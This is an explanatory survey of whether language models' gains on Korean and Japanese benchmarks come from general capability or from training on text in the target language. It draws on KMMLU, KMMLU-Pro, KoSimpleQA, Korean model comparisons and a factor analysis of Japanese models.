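# Cross-lingual transfer in large language models: do gains on non-English benchmarks come from general capability or from training in the target language?

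## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. They use this skill to answer questions, translate and write. Most well-known models learn mostly from English text, yet they do reasonably well on exams in Korean, Japanese or Arabic, and newer models tend to do better than older ones. Cross-lingual transfer is improvement in one language that comes from training on text in another. It is hard to tell how much of the progress outside English comes from this transfer and how much comes from training on text in the language itself.

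Son, Lee and colleagues (2024) built KMMLU, a test for language models made from real Korean exams, many of them for professional licences. After running 27 models on it, they concluded that non-Korean models had improved through "capabilities unrelated to Korean", but they also stressed the importance of Korean training for "Korea-specific contexts". Both claims can be true only if a Korean exam score depends on several kinds of knowledge and skill, some of which a model can learn from any language and some of which it mostly can't.

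### What turns on the answer

Suppose a developer with a fixed budget wants a model that works well for Koreans. If Korean scores rise mainly because models get better at reasoning in general, the developer should buy computing power and good text in whatever language has the most of it, and the model's Korean will improve without much special effort. If the models instead lack facts that only Korean sources record, more English text won't help much. The South Korean government will have to choose the language of the training data for a project that starts in 2027. It plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 Nvidia chips and 800 billion won on the data, as Nam reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026).

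Readers of a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score, have a similar problem. In October 2026 researchers at Seoul National University published 9,396 questions for testing models in Korean, and foreign models scored highest in all seven areas, according to 서 (2026), in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*. The headline presents this as a result about Korean-language ability, but three of the seven areas are basic science, advanced science and mathematics, where a strong reasoner could plausibly come first with fairly ordinary Korean. Other areas, such as following the context of a literary passage, depend more on the language.

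South Korea's state contest for a national AI model also depends on a judgement about this question. In its second round, benchmarks (standard tests for models) counted for 40 points out of 100, experts for 35 and users for 25. A global index of model performance carried 25 of the benchmark points, and a Korean public agency's own benchmark carried the other 15. The startup Motif scored 47 on the global index, ten points ahead of the next team, but the ministry eliminated it with the lowest overall result (Lee, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, 2026). The index combines nine tests, including office work, banking tasks, coding and physics, and none of those listed in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) is a test of Korean. The ministry also cited practical use and the models' independence, so the dispute was not only about language. Still, anyone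 who sets such weights has to judge how much a score on general tests is worth to Korean users.

### How developers train a model

Before a model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Developers usually build a tokenizer by finding chunks that occur often in a sample of text. When the sample is mostly English, common English words stay whole and Korean words break into small fragments.

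The number of tokens a text needs varies widely with the tokenizer and the language. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from a consortium led by SK Telecom, compares three tokenizers on the same general Korean texts. The average text takes about 527 tokens with the consortium's own tokenizer, 812 with one from OpenAI and 906 with that of Qwen3, a Chinese model. The three nearly tie on general English texts. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that Chinese, Japanese and Korean need roughly 2.5 to 4.7 times as many tokens per character as English. This somewhat overstates the difference, because a Korean character is a whole syllable and carries more information than an English letter. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) instead compares texts with the same content and finds that Hindi needs over four times as many tokens as English. Users of languages that need more tokens pay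 more, wait longer and often get worse answers.

The model consists of parameters, usually billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of raw text. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For a single token it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss.

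Researchers often use loss on Korean text as a convenient measure of Korean ability because it requires no test questions. But loss can fall for many reasons, since better grammar, more facts and better reasoning all make the next token easier to predict. Average loss per token is also not reliably comparable across models with different tokenizers. If one model splits a passage into 527 tokens and another splits it into 906, the two averages cover different sets of predictions.

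Training budget, a rough measure of effort, is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Son and colleagues multiply this by six to convert it into arithmetic operations, so a model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations. A model's total budget can be far larger than its budget for one language. Meta's Llama-2 is an example of English-dominant training, in which most of the text is English and other languages have small shares. Son and colleagues put Korean at 0.06% of its 2 trillion tokens, so its Korean budget was about 1/1,700 of its total budget.

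Yet 0.06% of 2 trillion is 1.2 billion tokens, the equivalent of thousands of novels, so a model trained mostly on English may have been trained on more Korean text than any Korean person has read. Even where developers try to filter out other languages, some text probably gets through, and Son and colleagues suspected that foreign models first got their ability to answer Korean questions from this text. If so, "unrelated to Korean" is a little too strong, because a model would need some Korean training to apply its general abilities to Korean questions.

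Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large body of raw text, here usually in the target language. The target language is the non-English language in which the model will be tested. Developers may also add tokens for that language, such as Korean word pieces, to the tokenizer's vocabulary, and the model then has to learn these too.

### How researchers test one

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a few options each, and the score is the percentage of right answers. With four options, as in KMMLU, guessing gives 25%. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Its expected score is then

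s = k + (1 − k)/4.

If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer to a four-choice question, a score of 40% means it knows 20% of the answers, and a score of 55% means it knows 40%. The score rises by 15 points while the share of known answers doubles. Real models often have a hunch even when they don't know the answer, but the formula is useful for showing that scores near chance can be misleading.

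Benchmarks also differ in where their questions come from. A translated benchmark uses questions translated into the target language, usually from English. The best-known source is MMLU, an English test of 57 subjects from basic mathematics to law. Son and colleagues object that machine translation introduces errors and unnatural phrasing, and that some MMLU questions assume familiarity with American law or slang. *MultiNRC* (2025) likewise objects that translated reasoning problems keep their English-speaking settings. A native benchmark, made from questions originally written in the target language, avoids these problems. But its questions have no ready-made English version, so one can't readily tell whether a model failed because of the language or the content.

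### Three things that can raise a Korean score

General capability is reasoning skill plus widely documented knowledge, which a model can use to answer questions in any language. Language proficiency is how well the model understands and writes Korean. Local knowledge covers Korea's law, history, institutions and culture, which people write about mainly in Korean.

Korean developers sort their own tests in a similar way. *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) compares the internet company Naver's model with Korean-focused models to show its fluency and with general models to show its "language-agnostic core competencies". *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), from the telecoms company KT, has separate categories for Korean comprehension (honorifics, proverbs, idioms), reasoning, society and culture, and general knowledge. The categories don't fully separate Korean knowledge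 from general knowledge, though. KT's general knowledge category covers natural science as well as Korean law, so a model could do well there by being good at either.

Two questions make the division concrete. Here is the first, which a Korean exam would pose in Korean:

> Which of the following is not a solution of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0? (1) 1 (2) 2 (3) 3 (4) 4

The solutions are 1, 2 and 3, so the answer is 4. The problem tests both general capability and knowledge of Korean. A model that can't substitute numbers into a cubic will get it wrong, and so will a model that does the algebra perfectly but misses the Korean word 아닌 ("is not"), because it will pick one of the three solutions. A problem can also require local knowledge. If this one were about the floor area of a flat in *pyeong*, the traditional Korean unit of about 3.3 square metres, a model would need to know the unit before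 it could start.

The other question, a KMMLU sample printed by Son and colleagues, asks for the minimum legal distance between the outer wall of an apartment building and the boundary of a road. Reasoning can't produce this number, so a model that never saw the regulation can only guess. But a model can also fail for at least four other reasons, so the question is not a pure test of local knowledge. The model may have read the rule and not recognise it behind the formal legal Korean of the question. It may have read the rule only once and been too small to retain it, in which case a larger model might have learned it from the same text. It may also have learned a version that has since changed. The rule comes from the regulation on housing construction standards, and the ministry responsible has drafted an amendment that would cut some required distances between housing and factories from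 50 metres to as little as 25, according to asiae.co.kr's *MOLIT to Ease Noise and Setback Regulations...Overhauls Noise Measurement Standards System*. Finally, the exam itself may be wrong. *KLEAR* (2026) notes that a later, refined version of KMMLU had to deal with ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and leaked answers.

Right answers are just as ambiguous. A model with no knowledge of Korean law can use common sense to rule out an absurd distance and guess among the other three, which raises its chance of being right from one in four to one in three.

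Translating the apartment question into English changes more than its language. The Korean wording names the regulation and mentions parking lots as well as roads, while the English version printed beside it says only "regulations" and omits the parking lots. A model that does worse in English might do so because it has fewer clues. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general form of the problem. A model may understand English better and yet find a local fact more easily when asked in the local language. Comparing the two raw scores shows only which effect was larger.

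### Three questions that sound alike

Much of the disagreement about "capabilities unrelated to Korean" comes from running these together:

- Does training on English help a model in Korean?
- Does training on Korean help a model in Korean?
- What does a rise in a Korean score show?

To find out whether English helps, one would train two models on the same Korean text and give one of them more English. If that model does better in Korean, there is transfer; if it does worse, there is interference, or negative transfer, where training on one language harms another. To find out whether Korean helps, one would hold the English fixed and vary the Korean. Both can help, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. If the total number of training tokens is fixed, each Korean token takes the place of an English one. Korean text might therefore help when a developer adds it to the existing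 training text but hurt when it replaces more useful text.

What a rising score shows is a different kind of problem, because it concerns the abilities behind the answers, and the text that went in does not settle that. English and Korean text can each feed all three abilities, at least in principle:

| Ability | Possible route from English text | Possible route from Korean text |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Textbooks, code, worked mathematics | The same kinds of material in Korean |
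| Language proficiency | Patterns that languages share; pages that mix or translate languages | Direct practice with vocabulary and grammar |
| Local knowledge | English accounts of Korean history or law | Statutes, exams, news, everyday writing |

Read strictly, Son and colleagues' phrase is about which abilities raised the scores of foreign models. It does not imply that training on Korean text would have done little for those models, and their recommendation suggests they did not believe this.

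Comparisons of released models show what happens at realistic scale, but those models differ in size, data and many other respects at once. Controlled pretraining and continued pretraining can isolate the effect of particular training text, though usually in smaller models. Studies of a model's internals can show whether it uses the same mechanisms for two languages. To learn which ability a score reflects, researchers ask matched questions in two languages or build tests that hold one factor fixed. *KLEAR*, for example, reworks Korean exam questions so that they require the same knowledge.

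## Korean benchmark scores across released models

Comparisons of released models are the easiest evidence to gather on this question, because anyone can run a finished model on an exam. This section starts with the 2024 KMMLU comparison. Newer models score much higher than the ones it tested, but it shows the pattern that needs explaining, and later comparisons share its weaknesses.

### KMMLU in 2024

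Son and colleagues gathered 371,002 questions from Korean exams, discarded duplicates and broken items, and kept for the test 35,030 that human candidates had most often got wrong. These cover 45 subjects. Most come from licence exams, which usually require 80% to pass. Each of the 27 models read five solved examples before a question and then had to answer without working anything out in writing. Nine of the results, in per cent correct:

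| Model | Main training languages | Science | Humanities and social science | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot-Ko 12.8B | Korean | 29.3 | 27.1 | 29.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | English | 33.8 | 26.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | English | 41.2 | 41.2 | 40.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 44.6 | 40.5 | 42.5 |
| Yi-34B | English, Chinese | 44.3 | 47.0 | 43.9 |
| Gemini Pro | undisclosed | 51.3 | 49.9 | 50.2 |
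| Qwen-72B | English, Chinese | 50.7 | 54.4 | 50.8 |
| HyperCLOVA X | Korean, English | 50.8 | 59.7 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 60.0 | 63.7 | 60.0 |

The research group EleutherAI trained Polyglot-Ko only on Korean text, using 167 to 219 billion tokens depending on the model's size. Llama-2-70B was trained on only about 1.2 billion Korean tokens but scored 11 points higher than the largest Polyglot-Ko. If both models guessed at random on the questions they couldn't solve, Llama-2-70B could solve about 20% of the questions and Polyglot-Ko about 6%.

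Scores near the bottom are not very reliable. The smallest Qwen model got 18.5% overall, worse than random guessing, and 9.4% in the humanities. Models could score below chance because they were free to write anything and got no credit when they didn't write one of the four answer letters.

The difference between science and humanities scores varies a good deal from model to model. HyperCLOVA X scores nearly nine points higher in the humanities than in science, and GPT-4 nearly four points higher. Llama-2-70B scores the same in both, and GPT-3.5 scores four points lower in the humanities. Knowledge of Korea may not explain all of HyperCLOVA X's gap, because the humanities group includes psychology, little of which is specific to Korea. HyperCLOVA X scored 58.7% in psychology and Gemini Pro 47.0%, and better Korean may explain some of that lead.

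Overlooking the word for "not" would be a crude sign of weak Korean. Nearly half of the humanities questions contain a negation, compared with a fifth of the science questions. Yet GPT-4 scored 65.5% on negated questions and 57.9% on the rest, and Llama-2-70B did equally well on both. Son and colleagues suggest that negated questions mostly test recall, which is easier for models, so these scores don't rule out a small language problem.

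### Korean text was not the only difference

Llama-2 was trained on about ten times as many tokens as Polyglot-Ko. The 70B version also has over five times as many parameters, which makes its training compute 50 to 65 times as large. So it could have scored higher on Korean benchmarks even if each Korean token had helped as much as many English ones.

Llama-2-13B is a fairer comparison because it is almost the same size as Polyglot-Ko 12.8B. It was trained on ten times as much text, hardly any of it Korean, and scored two points higher overall but slightly lower in the humanities. This could suggest that Korean text improves Korean scores far more per token than English text does, but the evidence is weak because both models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

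The scores still support the claim that, through transfer, a model trained at very large scale mostly on English can outscore one trained at small scale entirely on Korean, even on a Korean exam. More Korean text might still have helped Llama-2 a good deal, since further training on Korean raised Yi-34B's score from 43.9% to 50.5%.

### How high a model can score without Korean facts

Two of the KMMLU authors read ten questions from each subject, 450 in all, and judged that 20.4% required knowledge specific to Korea, such as its laws or customs. Imagine a model that reads Korean perfectly, knows everything else, and guesses blindly at those questions. Its expected score is

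0.796 × 100 + 0.204 × 25 = 79.6 + 5.1 = 84.7%.

With a sample of 450, the true share could easily be 17% or 24%, which would put the ceiling at about 87% or 82%.

A model that guessed blindly on every Korea-specific question in KMMLU would lose about 15 points. GPT-4, the best model in 2024, scored 60%, so missing local knowledge can explain only about 15 of the 40 points it lost. A model could rise from 60% past the 80% pass mark without learning any new facts about Korea. A rising KMMLU score alone is therefore not evidence that a model's local knowledge has improved.

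Son and colleagues used a keyword search and then their own reading to pick out 1,305 test questions that need knowledge of Korea. GPT-4 got 51.2% of these right. If they are typical, Korea-specific questions account for roughly 10 of the 40 points GPT-4 lost (0.204 × 48.8), and it lost the other 30 on questions that a well-read foreigner with good enough Korean could answer. Apart from Korean reading skill, then, "capabilities unrelated to Korean" fairly describes most of what KMMLU can measure.

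Knowledge of Korea seems to require a large model as well as Korean text. On the 1,305 questions, Polyglot-Ko 12.8B scored 27.9%, barely above chance, while Llama-2-70B scored 34.9%, even though Polyglot-Ko was trained on over a hundred times as much Korean text. Polyglot-Ko may have been too small to retain many of the facts in that text, or too weak to apply them to exam questions.

### Where HyperCLOVA X did better

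Naver trained HyperCLOVA X on roughly equal parts of Korean, code and other languages, mostly English. GPT-4 beat it in 40 of KMMLU's 45 subjects. The best-known exception is Korean history, where Son and colleagues report 44% for HyperCLOVA X in their discussion and 42% in their detailed results, against 35% for GPT-4. The subject appears to have only 100 questions, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. But HyperCLOVA X also led by nine points on patents and by six on the cultural subset of the 1,305 questions, so its advantage is probably real, though limited to a few areas.

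Son and colleagues also let models reason step by step on 4,104 hard questions. GPT-4 Turbo improved in applied science, from 28.3% to 34.8%, but fell in the humanities, from 33.4% to 19.7%. HyperCLOVA X improved in every category. They presume that the Korean context in the humanities is hard to learn from other languages. But they selected the questions using wrong answers from HyperCLOVA X and three other models, which weakens this evidence. HyperCLOVA X rose from 17.1%, well below chance, to 27.1%, which is about chance.

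Naver's own tests in *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* allow a more useful comparison because HyperCLOVA X and Llama-2-70B scored nearly the same on general English benchmarks, which partly controls for general capability. Among the Korean tests, HAE-RAE Bench covers Korean vocabulary, history, general knowledge and reading. CLIcK, which *KLEAR* also draws on, has 1,995 questions about Korean culture and language, and Naver used the parts on popular culture, politics and tradition.

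| Test | HyperCLOVA X | Llama-2-70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English exams) | 68.0 | 69.3 | −1.3 |
| KMMLU | 53.4 | 40.3 | +13.1 |
| CLIcK, three topics | 83.3 | 68.0 | +15.3 |
| HAE-RAE Bench | 84.1 | 57.8 | +26.3 |
| TriviaQA (English trivia) | 63.6 | 75.6 | −12.0 |

Korean training seems to have raised scores substantially, especially on the most Korea-specific questions. The tradeoff was weaker performance on English trivia. These scores can't be used to separate language proficiency from local knowledge, since HAE-RAE Bench tests both, and Naver has not disclosed its model's size. Still, general capability can't easily explain a 26-point lead when the two models tie on MMLU.

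### Recalling obscure Korean facts

On multiple-choice exams, a model can eliminate options or guess. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) gave no answer options in *KoSimpleQA*. They had people write 938 short questions with a single correct answer about Korean culture, from traditional holidays to details of television variety shows, and kept only questions that at least one of four strong commercial models got wrong. Their F-score combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with the share it answers correctly among those it attempts, so a wrong answer lowers the score more than declining to answer.

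Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED, with 14 billion parameters, had the highest F-score among the standard models at 32.6. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion, scored 15.7, and Kanana 1.5, another Korean model, matched it with 2.1 billion. On SimpleQA, an English test of the same type, Llama ranked first among the largest models of each family and HyperCLOVA X SEED ranked eighth. Ko and colleagues hypothesize that Korean developers train on a higher proportion of Korean text. They call this plausible but don't claim to have tested it, because developers rarely publish the proportions.

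Some of the paper's results fit this hypothesis badly. LG's EXAONE 4.0, a Korean model with 32 billion parameters, scored 17.3, while Google's multilingual Gemma 3, with 27 billion, scored 28.3. VARCO-8B, also Korean, scored 5.4, about the same as the Llama model of its size. Either Korean developers differ greatly in how much Korean text they use, or the kind of text matters as much as the amount. Naver, which runs a large Korean search engine, might well have more pages about variety shows than LG, an electronics firm. Naver built the winning model and employs most of the paper's authors, although nothing in the way they collected the questions obviously favours it.

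Within each family, larger models scored higher. HyperCLOVA X SEED rose from 3.6 at 0.5 billion parameters to 32.6 at 14 billion. Step-by-step reasoning helped much less, adding about two points for both the 14-billion-parameter SEED model and Qwen3-32B.

Ko and colleagues also translated the questions into English to check whether foreign models knew the facts but couldn't recall them when asked in Korean. Qwen3-32B improved from 10.5% correct to 14.5%, still far below the Naver model's 31.6% in Korean, so most of the gap was probably due to facts Qwen didn't know. The Naver model dropped to 8.5% in English, mainly because it declined to answer 45% of the questions.

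### Puzzles that need Korean culture and a chain of reasoning

A test can draw heavily on Korean culture and still depend mostly on general capability. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) presents program-generated puzzles based on everyday Korean knowledge. In one kind, someone mentions a birthday on a national holiday, and the model must work out a date in the lunar calendar. In the other, the model must infer people's ages from how politely they speak to one another and then name someone's zodiac animal. The first kind takes five steps to solve, and the second takes up to seven.

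OpenAI's o1 averaged 45% on 50 puzzles of each kind, compared with 30% for GPT-4o and 12% for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. EXAONE 3.5, LG's 32-billion-parameter Korean model, got 1%. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations got almost nothing right, and scores rose sharply above that point.

They favour the explanation that errors compound. A model that gets each of seven steps right 60% of the time solves the whole puzzle 0.6⁷ = 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it solves the puzzle 48% of the time. Steady progress on each step then looks like a sudden jump in the final score. To check this, they fitted a line through the smaller models' accuracy on each step and used it to predict the larger models' accuracy. The predictions held for every step except the last, where the earlier errors had accumulated.

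The threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ operations looks too high, probably by a factor of around ten. They place the jump between EXAONE 3.5 32B and Qwen2.5-14B, but by their own formula a model with 14 billion parameters would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. SK Telecom's A.X K1, from 2026, used about 10 trillion. The explanation doesn't depend on the number, though, and it would account for EXAONE's failure. A large training set of any origin is likely to contain holiday dates and forms of address, so the hard part is chaining these facts together without a mistake.

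### Licence exams in 2025

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-Redux to Pro*, used GPT-4o to check KMMLU's test set and estimated that 7.66% of the questions were faulty. KMMLU-Redux, their cleaned and harder version, has 2,587 questions from technical qualification exams. Models ranked almost exactly the same on it as on KMMLU, so the faults had not distorted the earlier comparison much. The new KMMLU-Pro has 2,822 questions from the latest official exams for 14 licensed professions, including lawyers, accountants and pharmacists.

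Foreign models scored highest on KMMLU-Pro, with o1 at 78.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 77.7%. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 67.7%, ahead of the similarly sized Qwen3-32B at 61.1% and about level with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at 68.2%. Most of the benchmark's authors work at LG. All these scores come from models that reason at length before answering. Without that reasoning, EXAONE's lead over Qwen3-32B shrank from more than six points to about one, which would be surprising if the lead came only from knowing more Korean facts.

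The results by profession are more informative about local knowledge. To pass, a model usually needs 60% overall and at least 40% in each subject. Many models passed the medical exams, but most failed the law and tax exams. None of the leading models passed the exams for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents, or for public accountants. Three models, including o3-mini, scored over 85% on the pharmacists' exam but failed because they scored below the minimum in the section on Korean pharmacy law.

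Hong and colleagues also varied how long two models could reason before answering. More reasoning raised both models' overall scores but barely changed their scores on the judicial scriveners' exam. Switching reasoning on helped many models with accountancy, which involves a lot of calculation. This is roughly what one would expect if reasoning helps a model calculate but can't supply regulations it never learned.

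Such tables can mislead because a model's score may depend on the language of the instructions. On KMMLU-Pro, whose questions stayed in Korean, Llama-4-Scout scored 58.1% with English instructions but 28.7% with Korean ones, because it ignored the required answer format when instructed in Korean. Hong and colleagues therefore tested the reasoning models with both sets of instructions and reported the better result.

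### Korean and foreign models in 2026

By 2026 the best open models had caught up with the best closed models of the year before. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares A.X K2, the successor to A.X K1, with six foreign open-weight models, five of which appear here. KoBALT tests Korean grammar and usage, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of research-level academic questions.

| Model | KMMLU-Pro | CLIcK | KoBALT | Humanity's Last Exam |
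|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 (South Korea) | 80.5 | 91.6 | 73.0 | 27.8 |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 68.9 | 85.3 | 51.0 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash (China) | 78.8 | 89.6 | 75.3 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3.5 (China) | 78.4 | 88.4 | 69.9 | 27.3 |
| GLM-5.1 (China) | 76.5 | 88.8 | 72.0 | 28.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (China) | 73.4 | 80.9 | 66.0 | 35.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (US) | 69.2 | 84.1 | 59.1 | 26.6 |

General capability doesn't fully determine the Korean scores. Kimi-K2.6 scores highest of these models on Humanity's Last Exam but lowest on CLIcK. A.X K2 has middling scores on the academic questions but ranks first on two of the three Korean tests. Its Korean web text totaled nearly 1.2 trillion tokens, about a thousand times as much Korean text as Llama-2 had.

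However, all this Korean text gave A.X K2 only a small lead. It beat DeepSeek-V4 Flash by 1.7 points, or about 50 questions, on KMMLU-Pro and by 2.0 points on CLIcK. In 2024, HyperCLOVA X led Llama-2-70B by 15 points on part of CLIcK. With scores now around 90%, CLIcK may be too easy to show a large lead. On SK Telecom's in-house Korean test, A.X K2 was one point ahead of Qwen3.5 in common sense but nearly eight behind in science and mathematics.

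A.X K2 also improved on A.X K1 in both Korean and general benchmarks. Its score rose by almost 12 points on KMMLU-Pro and 22 on KoBALT, and more than tripled on Humanity's Last Exam. SK Telecom trained it on fewer tokens than A.X K1, about 8.5 trillion against 10 trillion, after filtering them more strictly. The company also refreshed its Korean web text, so better Korean data may explain part of the improvement.

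Among mid-sized models, Korean developers still lead on Korean tests. Naver's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) reports a clear lead over foreign models of similar size that handle both text and images, but lower scores than some rivals on English benchmarks. Among the most capable models, the Korean lead has probably disappeared. SK Telecom left the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google out of its comparison, and foreign models scored highest in every area of Seoul National University's October test. However, that test is broad, and multiple-choice exams like KMMLU-Pro and CLIcK draw on material that is easy to find online. Korean models had their largest advantage on questions about obscure facts without answer choices, where Ko and colleagues ranked only open models of up to 70 billion parameters.

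## Statistical comparisons across many models

Comparing only two or three models makes it hard to tell whether a high Korean score comes from training on Korean text, a larger model or a better developer. A pattern that holds across dozens of models is less likely to come from one model's quirks. Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, looked for such patterns in Japanese, partly because Japanese companies and research groups had released unusually many models.

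Their 35 models have between 6 and 72 billion parameters. Fifteen were trained mainly on English before continued pretraining on 18 to 175 billion Japanese tokens. Japanese developers trained another five from scratch on English and 130 billion to 1.05 trillion Japanese tokens. Of the rest, eleven are mainly English and four are multilingual. The team used base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions.

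Each model was tested on ten benchmarks in Japanese and nine in English. Three of the Japanese benchmarks are translated from English: JMMLU from the MMLU exams, MGSM from the GSM8K arithmetic problems and JHumanEval from the HumanEval programming tasks. Two more, NIILC and JEMHopQA, consist of encyclopedia questions, many of them about Japan's history, geography and notable people. Others cover common sense, reading, summarising and translation.

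### Which scores rise together

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 if the models' scores on two tests fall exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and negative if one score tends to fall as the other rises. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that the line accounts for, so when r is 0.9, the line accounts for 81% of the variation.

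Saito and colleagues found that models which do well on MMLU, arithmetic and code tests in English almost always do well on the Japanese translations. The correlations between English and Japanese scores were 0.91 for MMLU, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.98 for code.

By contrast, scores on NIILC, a set of Japanese encyclopedia questions, correlate negatively with scores on most of the English tests, and scores on English-to-Japanese translation barely correlate with them. In this sample, a model's English exam scores are almost no help in predicting whether it can answer questions about Japan.

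### From nineteen scores to a few factors

Nineteen tests have 171 pairwise correlations, which is too many to take in. Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses them. It begins by rescaling each test so that the models' average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, since otherwise tests with widely spread scores would dominate. It then finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, then the combination that captures most of what is left while being uncorrelated with the one before, and so on. Saito and colleagues kept four of these components, which approximate every score as

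x_ij ≈ s_i1·u_j1 + s_i2·u_j2 + s_i3·u_j3 + s_i4·u_j4.

Here x_ij is the rescaled score of model i on test j, s_ik is how much of component k the model has, and the loading u_jk is how strongly the test depends on that component. In matrix form this is X ≈ SUᵀ, where the columns of U are the leading eigenvectors of the correlation matrix.

The four components account for 65.2%, 15.4%, 7.0% and 3.2% of the variation in scores. The first has similar loadings on most tests in both languages, so the team interprets it as general ability. The second depends mainly on NIILC, JEMHopQA and translation into Japanese, and they call it Japanese ability. The third covers arithmetic and code in both languages. They regard the fourth as a residual with no clear meaning.

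As a check, they dropped the 15 continued-pretraining models and repeated the analysis on the 20 trained from scratch. The same components appeared, with the general factor at 65.6% and the Japanese factor at 17.0%. The share of a test's variance that a factor explains can be calculated from their printed loadings as 19 (the number of tests) times the factor's overall share times the square of the loading. For JMMLU and the general factor, this is 19 × 0.656 × 0.26² = 0.84. The figures below are approximate because the loadings have only two decimals.

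| Test | General factor | Japanese factor |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (English trivia) | 84% | 0% |
| JMMLU (exams translated into Japanese) | 84% | 6% |
| JSQuAD (Japanese reading) | 72% | 5% |
| Translation from Japanese to English | 66% | 20% |
| Translation from English to Japanese | 1% | 94% |
| JEMHopQA (Japanese encyclopedia questions) | 4% | 74% |
| NIILC (Japanese encyclopedia questions) | 3% | 94% |

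Translating out of Japanese depends on the general factor, since it mostly requires reading Japanese, which strong models seem to manage with little Japanese text. Translating into Japanese requires writing it well and depends on the Japanese factor. So the Japanese factor appears to combine local knowledge with part of language proficiency. PCA can't separate the two, perhaps because models learn both from the same Japanese text. Summarising in Japanese doesn't fit this account, since it also requires writing Japanese but depends on the general factor.

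The 65% depends on which tests were included, so it does not measure the share of Japanese ability that is general. Each of the 19 tests contributes one nineteenth of the total variation, so the three tests that define the Japanese factor contribute 15.8%, almost exactly that factor's share. If the team had used ten quizzes about Japan instead of two, the Japanese factor would have explained a much larger share.

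### Training budgets by language

To find out where the two abilities come from, Saito and colleagues calculated a separate training budget (parameters times tokens) for each language. Swallow 70B, a version of Llama 2 with continued pretraining, was trained on 102 billion Japanese tokens. Sarashina2-7B, trained from scratch, has a tenth of the parameters but was trained on 1.05 trillion, so the two models' Japanese budgets are nearly equal.

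They then correlated each factor with the logarithm of each budget. The logarithm is appropriate if every tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount of ability.

| Training budget | Correlation with general factor | Correlation with Japanese factor |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Japanese | weak | 0.78 |
| All languages | 0.94 | 0.19 |

Some developers do not publish their token counts, so the correlations with the English budget cover at most 27 models and those with the Japanese budget at most 25. Among models trained from scratch, the correlation between English budget and the general factor was again 0.92 (16 models), and the correlation between Japanese budget and the Japanese factor was again 0.78 (10 models).

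Saito and colleagues conclude from this that there is "no strong motivation" for using Japanese text to improve academic, arithmetic and coding ability, and that Japanese text mainly improves knowledge of Japan and translation into Japanese. The second claim is better supported than the first.

### Does the general factor come from English?

The total budget predicts the general factor slightly better than the English budget does. Saito and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but argue that English must matter more, because the Japanese budget correlates only weakly with the general factor. This argument is weak because hardly any of the models had enough non-English training text to separate the effect of English from that of total text. They estimate that English made up 90% of Llama 2's training text and 95% of Llama 3's, so the English and total budgets are nearly equal for many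 of the models. The largest known Japanese budget for any model is 1.05 trillion tokens, compared with an estimated 14.25 trillion English tokens for Llama 3.

Nobody had trained a model on 14 trillion tokens of Japanese. If someone had, it might have been just as good at arithmetic and code. The data fit the hypothesis that general ability grows with the total amount of training in any language at least as well as the hypothesis that English is special. The difference may not matter much to a developer, since far more English text is available.

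### The same questions in two languages

The three highest correlations are each between a test and its own translation. Some agreement would arise just because the models answer the same questions, including any that happen to suit a particular model. To address this, Saito and colleagues estimate how much scores would vary if each language had its own random questions. MGSM has 250 problems, so a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 250), or about 3 percentage points. The models' scores on it have a standard deviation of nearly 25 points, so luck with particular questions can't have produced the correlation.

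That resolves the statistical concern, but JMMLU still has the content of an American exam, and results on a real Japanese exam might differ. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question in five Nordic and Baltic languages in *Gold vs. Translation*. They gave 29 models machine-translated MMLU questions and seven sets of questions originally written in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian or Lithuanian.

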